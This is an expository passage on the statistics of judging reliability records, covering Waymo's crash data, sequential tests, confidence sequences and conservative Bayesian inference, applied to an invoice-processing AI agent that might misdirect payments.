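The RAND study called for 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but by September 2025, after 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes both. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider.

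Critics and defenders drew opposite conclusions from these two crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at Berkeley, that makes Waymo look worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles.

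But the units don't match. If three vehicles crash and one person dies, the human figure includes one death, but each of the three vehicles has been in a fatal crash. The Argument estimates that human drivers cover about 56 million miles for each fatal crash they are in, and by that measure Waymo looks slightly better than human drivers. Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo about half a death in 127 million miles.

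Two fatal crashes are too few to show whether the fatal crash rate is slightly higher or slightly lower than the human rate. At 95% confidence in each direction, the record up to September 2025 was consistent with anything from about a sixth of the human rate to nearly three times that rate.

The June 2026 record comes much closer to an answer. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's count was still two, the upper bound on its rate was 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 2.2. A third fatal crash would have raised the bound to 2.9. The count is unlikely to be higher than three, because Waymo lists only three crashes with a serious injury or worse, a category that includes fatal crashes, though it leaves out any for which it couldn't obtain a police report. The record therefore can't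 yet show that Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. If the count was two, about another month of driving without a fatal crash would have been enough to show this, but a result that close depends on the exact benchmark, and this one doesn't account for which streets the cars use.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman applies the rule of three to a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and calculates that Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one. His later estimates for a clear comparison are higher, at one billion miles in The New Republic and about two billion in Zipper's article. The higher estimates make sense for a fleet that is safer than human drivers but still has some fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had half the human rate, they would have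 only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. They would need to drive 1.9 billion miles to have about an 80% chance of passing a test that allows some fatal crashes.

The Argument maintains that the injury and airbag figures are enough to predict the result for deaths. Common failures are evidence about rare ones only when they have the same causes. The inference is reasonable for cars, because the collisions that injure people are often the kinds that kill them. The invoice company can't make a similar inference, because an agent can choose every cost code correctly and still accept a fraudster's bank details.

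### Objections to the human benchmark

Some critics doubt the comparison even for injuries. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happened.

Six months later, Teoh and colleagues published an independent analysis. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

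They still had to take the mileage from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need it, because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix can't show whether the total has fallen. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so no one can work out how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A principal has the same problem if a supplier reports an agent's failures but not how many tasks the agent attempted.

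Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while human drivers also use faster roads. In reply, Waymo points out that its benchmark leaves out freeways, uses crashes from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also matched vehicle types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

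These choices have a large effect on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, because they left out minor ones. Waymo's reduction is 90% by its own method and 76% by theirs. Its advantage in San Francisco is large either way, but the percentage is much less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. Neither benchmark shows how the cars would perform in regular snow, which these cities don't have.

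Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half their miles in California, and an empty car has no one inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their crash comparison were empty, and that this partly explains the low injury rate. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. The airbag figure is the better reply because it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury figure, so empty cars can explain only a small part of the difference.

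The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says it is measuring the change from how people drive now. It also cites a comparison with newer cars driven by humans, in which Waymo had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries over 25 million miles. The invoice company can likewise compare its agent with its current clerk or with the best clerk it could hire.

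Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues that no one can judge the cars' safety without knowing how much help they get. Waymo told Zipper that an outside auditor had found that its remote assistance follows industry standards, but that finding doesn't show how many crashes the staff prevent. The record is good evidence about the cars and staff working together. If Waymo cut the number of staff per car, the same record would be weaker evidence about how safe the cars are with less help available.

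Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its record, that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for each, and that it tests every release before using it on the road.

Waymo could restart its count of serious-injury crashes and show within three months that it still beats the human benchmark. Between its March and June 2026 updates, the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance rose from about 50 to about 58, while Waymo's own count apparently stayed at three. Human drivers would cover the distance added between those updates without a serious crash less than 0.1% of the time. The invoice company gathers evidence more slowly. If it restarted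 its count whenever the supplier changed the agent's model, it would lose up to 150 working days of evidence about misdirected payments each time.

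## Judging a record while it grows, and after a failure

The zero-failure test has a fixed length, but few principals wait until the end to look at the results. The clerk who checks the agent's invoices sees each result as it comes in, and the company would like to stop paying for checks as soon as the record is good enough. The company can watch the record without harming the test, but problems arise when it uses the results to decide how long the test lasts.

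### Stopping at the first good moment

A principal who wants 95% confidence that an agent fails on less than 1% of tasks can get it from 299 tasks with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If the principal chooses one of these tests in advance, an agent that fails on exactly 1% of tasks will pass it no more than 5% of the time.

A principal who checks the record after every task can end up using all four. If the agent fails once in the first 299 tasks, they wait until task 473. A second failure extends the wait to 628, and a third to 773. This gives the agent four chances to pass, and the probability that it passes on one of them is 10.7%, more than double what the principal intended.

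Each additional check raises the error rate further. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, discuss companies that test two versions of a web page and watch the results arrive. Someone who keeps checking until a standard test gives a positive result will eventually get one, even if the two versions are identical. With 10,000 observations, the error rate can be more than twice the stated rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in simulated surveys where respondents chose at random, so there was no real effect. Running a standard test after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

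Restarting the count after each failure is worse. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks will take about 1,900 tasks on average to complete 299 in a row without failing, so a principal who restarts the count will eventually trust it.

One remedy is to fix the test's length and the number of allowed failures before it begins, and to treat any other outcome as a fail. The principal can then check the record as often as they like, because the agent can pass only at the end. The other remedy is to use a rule designed for repeated checks.

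### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed such a rule in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In his sequential probability ratio test, the principal names two failure rates: a good rate p₀, at which they would want to accept the agent, and a bad rate p₁, at which they would want to reject it. After every task they work out how many times more likely the record would be from the bad agent than from the good one. After s successes and f failures, this ratio is

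Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᶠ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ˢ

The principal also chooses α, the acceptable chance of rejecting a good agent, and β, the acceptable chance of accepting a bad one. The rule is then:

- reject the agent once Λ is at least (1 − β)/α
- accept it once Λ is at most β/(1 − α)
- otherwise check another task

Suppose a good failure rate is 0.1%, a bad one is 1%, and the chance of error each way is 5%. The principal rejects the agent if the likelihood ratio of the bad rate to the good rate reaches 19, and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 10. In logarithms, a success subtracts 0.00905, and acceptance requires a total fall of ln(19), or 2.944. That takes 2.944/0.00905 = 325.4 successes, so the principal can accept after 326 clean tasks. A failure adds ln(10), or 2.303, which takes about 254 more clean tasks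 to cancel.

| Failures so far | Accept once this many tasks have succeeded | Reject if no more than this many had succeeded at the latest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

Wald's test needs at least 326 tasks to accept an agent, 27 more than the fixed zero-failure test for 1%, but it lets an agent fail and still pass. An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks has a 74% chance of passing the fixed test and about a 98% chance of passing Wald's. A fixed test that kept both error rates within 5% would take 628 tasks and allow two failures. Wald's takes an average of about 415 tasks for an agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks and about 250 for one that fails on 1%.

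Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low reaches a decision sooner on average, for either agent. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the usual thresholds are approximations, because the ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them. In this example the bad agent passes 5.1% of the time, slightly more than it should. Thresholds of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that both error rates stay within their limits, but raise the required clean run from 326 to 332.

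The guarantees cover only agents whose failure rates are at or outside the two named rates. An agent that fails on about 0.4% of tasks has a roughly even chance of passing, so the principal should set the bad rate at the highest failure rate it can tolerate and accept that some agents slightly better than that will fail the test.

Failures with a shared cause are a bigger problem, because two failures close together can be enough for rejection. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard for factory inspection, assumes that defects are independent. If one condition may have caused several defects in an item, the standard recommends recording only whether the item passed. For the same reason, the invoice company counts days instead of invoices when assessing the risk of a corrupted supplier list.

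For other misdirected payments, the company could set the bad rate at its tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and the good rate at 1 in 100,000. It would then need about 32,700 clean invoices, or 164 working days, and each misdirected payment would add another 128 days. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts Wald's test to the cheaper problem of finding out whether a change to an agent has made it worse. Each trial costs between one cent and one dollar, so stopping early saves the developer money.

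### Bounds that hold at every look

Some principals want a running estimate of how bad the agent could be, rather than a choice between two rates. An ordinary 95% confidence bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at one moment chosen in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop confidence sequences, which are series of bounds with at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however long the record grows. The principal can therefore check the bound after every task, stop when it is low enough, or continue past a planned stopping point.

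The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this for experiments that test claims about what the internal parts of an AI model do. The first look gets about 3 percentage points of the allowed error, the second 0.8, the third 0.3, and so on in a series that adds up to 5, so each look has to meet a stricter standard than the one before.

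Johari and colleagues use a likelihood ratio instead, but average it over many possible rates so nobody has to name a single good one. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% gets equal weight, an agent needs 984 clean tasks to bring the bound below 1%, compared with 299 for a single planned look. Much of the increase comes from giving weight to rates such as 50%, which a clean record rules out almost at once. A principal who only wants to test the 1% limit can spread the weight over rates below 1%, and then 449 clean tasks are enough.

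General-purpose formulas can require far more interactions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stopping rule for deciding whether a model's answers to a prompt break a rule too often. Its formula needs about 32,300 answers without a violation to show a rate below 1%, more than a hundred times the 299. Checking repeatedly explains only part of this increase, because a bound of the same type that checks only once would already need about 15,000. Both bounds allow for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, but rare failures vary much less. The version in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* would need about 139,000. These formulas suit averages near the middle of the range, but a principal judging a nearly clean record should use a method designed for outcomes that are either a success or a failure.

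Researchers now use confidence sequences to cut the cost of testing AI systems. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) applies them to agents that play games with hidden information, such as poker, and stops testing once it has estimated an agent's average winnings to within a chosen margin. By also correcting for luck, the method reduces the cost of evaluation 74-fold. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to tests whose next questions depend on earlier results. Both methods need fewer trials than a cruder method would, even though checking the results repeatedly always increases the number of trials needed for a given level of confidence.

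### Choosing the luckiest of many agents

Checking many agents' records once can mislead a principal as much as checking one agent's record many times. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 without a failure. If a principal tries 20 such agents on 50 tasks each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will complete them all. If the principal picks that agent, it still has only a 7.7% chance of completing the next 50 tasks without a failure, because it is no better than the other 19.

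The full zero-failure test doesn't solve this. It requires 59 clean tasks for a 5% limit, and there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 agents passes. The principal can divide the 5% error among the agents, allowing 0.25% for each, which raises the required run to 117 tasks. It usually takes fewer tasks to use the first round only to choose an agent, and then test the winner on 59 new tasks.

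*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses confidence sequences to choose among several configurations of a service. The method compares their automatic scores, has people audit some of the results, and stops when one configuration is clearly the best. But even the best of 20 agents may be worse than the principal can tolerate.

A principal may not know that the record they see was selected from several. A supplier might try 20 sets of instructions and show customers only the record of the best one. The principal should ask how many versions the supplier tried, or ignore the supplier's figures and start a new record. Someone who keeps rewording their own agent's instructions until it gets through 50 tasks, and then relies on that record, makes the same mistake.

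### Approving learned landing controllers

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, combine repeated looks at a record with a choice among several systems. They tested 12 programs that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated vehicle. The programs were copies saved at different stages of training, ten trained with a method called PPO and two with another called SAC. Each copy attempted up to 100 landings with random disturbances. A landing counted as safe only if the vehicle's position, speed, angle and leg contact were all within set limits.

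The researchers required a controller to land safely at least 95% of the time, and compared two rules for deciding whether it did. The plain rule approved any controller whose observed success rate was above 95%. The Bayesian rule started with every success rate equally likely and updated those probabilities after each landing. It approved a controller once the probability that its true success rate met the requirement reached 95%, and rejected it once that probability fell to 5%. It made no decision before the 30th landing.

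| Controller | Observed success | Plain rule | Probability of meeting the requirement | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2 million training steps | 99.0% | Approve | 0.96 | Approve |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | Approve | 0.57 | Undecided |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | Reject | 0.24 | Undecided |
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | Reject | 0.01 | Reject |

Both rules rejected the other eight. The important difference was over the PPO controller with 95.7% success. The plain rule approved it, although the evidence made it only slightly more likely than not that it met the requirement. If it kept succeeding at about that rate, it would need well over a thousand landings before the Bayesian rule approved it. The Bayesian rule also saved effort by rejecting nine bad controllers within 32 landings.

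The plain rule is a weak comparison, however, because it ignores the number of landings. An ordinary confidence bound would have caught the same mistake. With no failures, the Bayesian rule approves a controller after 58 landings, almost the same as the 59 given by the zero-failure formula. The successful controller's reported stopping point of 74 landings is also inconsistent with the stated settings, which allow approval only at 58 landings with no failures or at 92 with one.

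The prior determines whether it is safe to apply the Bayesian rule after every landing. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) argues for Bayesian testing when people monitor results continuously. If the prior correctly describes the controllers that come up for approval, no more than 5% of those approved will fall short, however often anyone checks. But a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely implies that half of all controllers crash more often than they land. For a controller that lands safely exactly 95% of the time, checking repeatedly gives a 7.8% chance of approval within 100 landings. If all 12 controllers had landed safely at exactly that rate, there would have been a 62% chance of approving at least one. Jiang and Yang leave it to future work to measure how often their rule approves controllers it shouldn't.

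### What to do after a failure

When a failure of the stated kind occurs, the principal should first pause that type of work, or go back to checking all of it, and find the cause. The principal may then discover that the agent had made the same mistake before without anyone noticing, which would mean that the record left out some failures. The invoice company, for example, would search its past payments for other suppliers whose bank details had changed.

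If the principal doesn't change the agent after a failure, the count continues and includes the failure. Under Wald's test, the company would then need about 25,600 more clean invoices than it did before the failure. The failure counts even when nobody can find its cause, because an unexplained failure can happen again.

If someone repairs the agent, the count starts again, because the old record belongs to a different agent. But restarting after an early failure can be less cautious than continuing the old count, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It had to handle 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it failed in fewer than one in 1,000. With one failure, the required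 total was 6,635. Software that failed in the 1,000th simulated emergency would therefore need 5,635 more successes if the count continued, but only 4,602 if it started again.

The safer rule is to require a repaired agent to complete either the full test or what remained of the continued count, whichever is longer. Here is how that works out for the invoice company under Wald's test.

| When the payment went astray | Further clean invoices if the agent is unchanged | If someone repaired it |
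|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 clean invoices | about 48,300 | about 48,300 |
| After 30,000 clean invoices | about 28,300 | about 32,700 |

The company should also limit the number of repairs. Littlewood and Wright note that software will eventually pass if its owners keep retesting it, even if they never fix anything. If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing each full test and its repairs achieve nothing, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

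### Why "we fixed it" is not enough

A supplier may argue that the repaired agent is better than the one that built the record, so the record should still count and the failure should not. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule can look pessimistic because it gives no credit for repairs. They defend it by arguing that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the failure rate. Evidence from conventional software suggests that faults' contributions vary by several orders of magnitude, and that many are very small. If the invoice agent trusted bank details in a forged email, a rule against doing so might remove nine tenths of its misdirected payments or one hundredth of them, and a single failure isn't enough to tell which.

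A repair can also add faults. Replaying the forged email will show whether the agent now rejects it, but not whether the new instruction makes the agent mishandle genuine changes of bank details. Littlewood and Wright could not put a limit on the harm from a bad repair, and they admit that their model leaves this possibility out. This is a good reason to require at least a full new test after a repair. It is a separate problem to decide how much of the old record still counts as evidence about the new version.

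The failure is also evidence about the agent's developers. If they missed one fault, they may have missed others that repairing the first won't fix. For this reason, Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a high probability of completing a certain amount of future work without a failure. When they required about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, the software still needed 4,602 successes if it never failed, but one failure raised the total to 9,229. Even software that failed on the last demand of its first test would need a second test slightly longer than the first.

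Those figures assume that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated them with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can defend. In one of their cases, the requirement rose from 4,602 demands to 46,861 with no failures, and from 9,229 to 52,320 after one failure. If an assessor can defend only the belief that the software has some chance of being perfect, the first failure shows that it isn't, and the assessor has no grounds for ruling out that it fails almost every time. No later run of successes, however long, can then meet the requirement.

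## Counting evidence from tests, other users and earlier versions

A principal usually knows something about an agent before its first task. The developer has tested it, other companies may already use it, and it may be a new version of an agent with a long record. The zero-failure formula leaves out this evidence, but a prior can include it.

### How much the prior matters

In the simplest update, the principal starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the principal weights each rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance of n clean tasks at that rate. The probability that the rate is below p is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. To be 95% sure that its agent misdirects fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments, the invoice company would need 29,955 clean invoices, one fewer than the zero-failure formula requires.

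Under this prior, the agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the company's tolerance, so nobody would hire it. Other priors lead to very different requirements.

| Belief before the record begins | Clean invoices needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 29,955 |
| The Jeffreys prior | about 19,200 |
| 90% chance of 1 in 100,000, 10% chance of just over 1 in 10,000 | 8,302 |
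| 90% chance of 1 in 100,000, 10% chance of 1 in 1,000 | 755 |

The last two rows both give the agent a 90% chance of being ten times better than the company needs. They differ only in how bad the agent would be otherwise, yet one requires 11 times as many invoices. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 1,000 would probably make that mistake within the first few thousand invoices. An agent just over the tolerance could easily complete several thousand without a mistake, so ruling it out takes many more invoices.

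### Assuming the worst prior

The company may have grounds for the 90%, but it can hardly defend a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference only requires the principal to name a goal q, stricter than the tolerable failure rate p, and state a confidence θ that the agent meets it. The method then assumes the worst prior consistent with that confidence.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved that this worst prior contains only two failure rates. It puts all of θ exactly at the goal, because an agent that barely meets the goal is less likely to produce a clean record than a better one. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the tolerable rate, because the least bad of the unacceptable agents is the most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean tasks, the principal's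 confidence that the agent meets the tolerable rate is at least

θ(1 − q)ⁿ / [θ(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. They took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the tolerable rate and a hundredth of it as the goal. With θ at 90%, the odds that the car meets the goal start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With θ at 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must be multiplied by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. The 275 million miles in the RAND study, which used no prior, correspond to a θ of about 50%.

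For the invoice company, with a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives these requirements.

| Starting confidence θ | Clean invoices needed for 95% confidence | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 42 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 87 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 164 |
| 10% | 57,100 | 286 |

A company that is already 95% confident needs no record, so the method is only as reliable as the grounds for θ. One of the method's developers concedes this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, writing that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The company also can't use this method to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, however many invoices the agent handles correctly, because it stated no belief about rates lower than its goal.

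### What one failure costs

The method requires much more evidence once a failure occurs. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence with θ at 90%, and then has a fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 1.49 billion more miles without another death to restore that confidence. A test that used no prior and allowed one death would require about 435 million miles in total.

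A death adds so much to the evidence required because the worst prior depends on the record. While the record is clean, the least favourable assumption is that a good car only just meets the goal. After a death, it is that a good car would be almost perfect, since such a car would be very unlikely to cause a death. The principal therefore also has to state the lowest realistic failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use one death in a million billion miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

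Suppose the lowest realistic rate for the invoice company is one misdirected payment in 10 million. A single misdirected payment would then raise the total number of invoices required from 8,300 to about 76,600. If the lowest realistic rate were 1 in a billion, the total would be about 122,600. Without a prior, one misdirected payment would raise the total only from 30,000 to 47,400.

A strong prior therefore makes the test shorter for an agent that never fails and longer for an agent that fails once. The company has to choose its method before the record begins, because a bad agent gets two chances to pass if the company starts with the prior and drops it after the first failure.

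The gap widens with more failures. With 43 deaths on record, Zhao and colleagues would require 78.9 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. That is 12 times the mileage required under a prior that treats every rate as equally likely.

### What can justify the starting confidence

Zhao and colleagues would base θ on the proportion of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, turned out to be as good as their developers intended. They advise some caution about the quality of such data. For an AI agent, a high test score isn't a substitute for this proportion. An agent that gets 99% of test invoices right may have almost no chance of meeting a target of fewer than 1 misdirected payment in 100,000.

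Suppose the company knows of ten comparable agents that passed the same tests, and nine of them met the goal. If it started out considering every possible share of agents meeting the goal equally likely, the chance that the next agent meets it is 10 in 12, or 83%. The company would then need 14,800 clean invoices, instead of the 8,300 it would need if θ were 90%. In practice, the company is unlikely to know of even one such agent, because it takes about 300,000 clean invoices to show that an agent meets a goal of 1 in 100,000.

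Developers' tests are more useful for common failures than for rare ones. A thousand realistic test invoices without a wrong cost code would rule out error rates above 0.3%, well within the company's 2% tolerance, but would provide little evidence about misdirected payments at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and risks, can also count against an agent. OpenAI's figures for Operator implied about one serious error in 200 tasks even when the user confirmed critical actions. A principal who read that could not reasonably be 90% confident of meeting a goal of 1 in 100,000 without some further safeguard.

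A simple safeguard outside the model is probably the best reason for a high θ. Zhao and colleagues argue this for self-driving cars, where a small subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The invoice company could write a short program that blocks any payment to an account its staff have not confirmed by telephone. Programmers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model, but the company would still have to make sure the agent can't edit the list of confirmed accounts or pay by another route.

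Someone still has to turn this evidence into a number. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend established methods for questioning experts, such as describing possible results and asking how surprised they would be by each. If several values of θ are defensible, they advise repeating the calculation with each. For the invoice company, lowering θ from 90% to 80% more than doubles the number of invoices required, so if its experts are split between the two values, it should plan for 17,300 invoices.

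The company must also avoid counting evidence twice. If it uses the developer's 1,000 test invoices to justify θ, it can't add them to the clean record as well.

### Records from other users

Unlike two clerks, two copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools should fail equally often on the same work, so their users can pool their records. If 100 companies each check 300 invoices and find no misdirected payments, together they have 30,000 clean invoices. A company that handles 200 invoices a day and needs that much evidence could get it in a day and a half this way, instead of 150 days alone.

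However, all copies share the same faults. If a new kind of forged email can get one copy to pay the wrong account, it can do the same at every company. A record that 100 companies build up in two days covers a wider range of suppliers than any one company could, but it provides almost no evidence about an email that fraudsters first send next month.

A long record can have the same weakness if conditions stay favourable throughout. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study assessors who doubt that outcomes are independent. A self-driving car, for example, might make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. They found that testing is futile without enough confidence beforehand, because good results eventually reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad similarly found that worst-case confidence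 rose at first as the clean record grew, then fell towards zero, because a long stretch of easy conditions can produce a clean run even from an unreliable system. The sensible response is to spread the record over different months, suppliers and workloads.

Other users' tasks may also differ from the principal's. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises models that treat all miles alike, since motorway driving in light traffic is likely to be much safer than city driving. He uses invented examples to show that such models, including conservative Bayesian inference, can be too optimistic. The guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference covers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only within the assessor's chosen model.

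Suppose an agent misdirects 1 in 200 payments to suppliers that have just changed their bank details, and no other payments. If 1% of the pooled invoices involve such a change, the overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the company's tolerance. If 20% of the company's own invoices involve one, the company's failure rate will be 1 in 1,000, ten times its tolerance.

Popov's remedy is to estimate a separate failure rate for each operating condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs. By this method, the pooled record may be weak evidence for the invoice company. Only 300 of 30,000 clean invoices would involve changed bank details, which rules out failure rates above about 1% on such invoices. These invoices make up a fifth of the company's work, so its overall failure rate could still be about 1 in 500.

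The company therefore needs to know what kinds of invoice the other users handled, as well as how many. It also needs the results from users who stopped using the agent after a failure, because a supplier that reports only its current customers' records would leave out some of the worst.

### When the agent changes

The strictest response to an update is to discard the old record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use were identical to the current ones. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this is too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

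Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's miles should count towards approving a new one. The principal states a second confidence, φ, that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If φ is 100%, the old version's miles count in full. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to approve it with θ at 90%. The new version still needs 19 million miles of its own if φ is 99%, and around 170 million if φ is 80%.

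The last figure looks absurd, because a car with no history would need only 69 million miles. The old version's clean record and an 80% chance that the new one is no worse seem to have raised the number of miles needed.

This is because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The 69-million-mile figure is based on 90% confidence that the car itself meets the goal. For the new version, the principal has stated only that it is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the old version and the 20% doubt about the change don't overlap, leaving 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. The old version's clean miles reduce only the doubt about the old version, so they raise that 70% to about 74%. The remaining confidence has to come from the new version's own miles.

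A principal can therefore start again with the lower figure of 69 million miles only if they have separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, such as a fresh set of tests.

As the old version's clean record becomes extremely long, worst-case confidence in the new version begins to fall. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that if the old version is almost perfect, the new one is just bad enough to be unacceptable. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version is almost perfect, and so, in this worst case, that the new one is unacceptable. Salako and colleagues agree that experience wouldn't normally support such a belief, but point out that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

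Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, remove the problem by requiring a stronger belief. The assessor must be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be. More clean miles on the old version then never reduce confidence in the new one. But even an endless clean record on the old version can give the new one a starting confidence of at most φ. If φ is 80%, the invoice company would still need at least 87 working days of clean invoices after the change.

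### Which changes justify confidence

The stronger belief is reasonable when a change only adds protection. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding a second, independent monitor that can also trigger a safety action. Barring a design error, the new system then fails only when the old one would have failed too. Adding a program that can block the invoice agent's payments but can't alter them is a change of this kind.

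Repairs justify somewhat less confidence, because they sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar repairs have made similar systems less reliable. Rewording an agent's instructions counts as a repair. The company can run the old and new versions on stored invoices, including the difficult ones. If the new version fails on an invoice that the old one handled correctly, the company can no longer claim 99% confidence that the new version is no worse. If both versions handle every invoice correctly, the company has learned little about rare failures.

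A new model can be worse than the one it replaces, even though better development methods may produce better systems on average. Princeton's reliability tracker showed that newer models aren't always more reliable, so a model's newness is weak evidence that it is no worse. Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a trend of improvement, because a single bad update can break it and nobody will know until the failures begin. An unchanged safeguard may also work less well with a new model, because the model may make different kinds of mistakes.

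The table shows what the invoice company would need after a change, if the old version had handled 8,300 invoices without misdirecting a payment and θ for that version was 90%.

| Basis for trusting the new version | Further clean invoices | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence that it is no worse | 2,400 | 12 |
| 95% confidence that it is no worse | 9,100 | 46 |
| 80% confidence that it is no worse | 21,900 | 110 |
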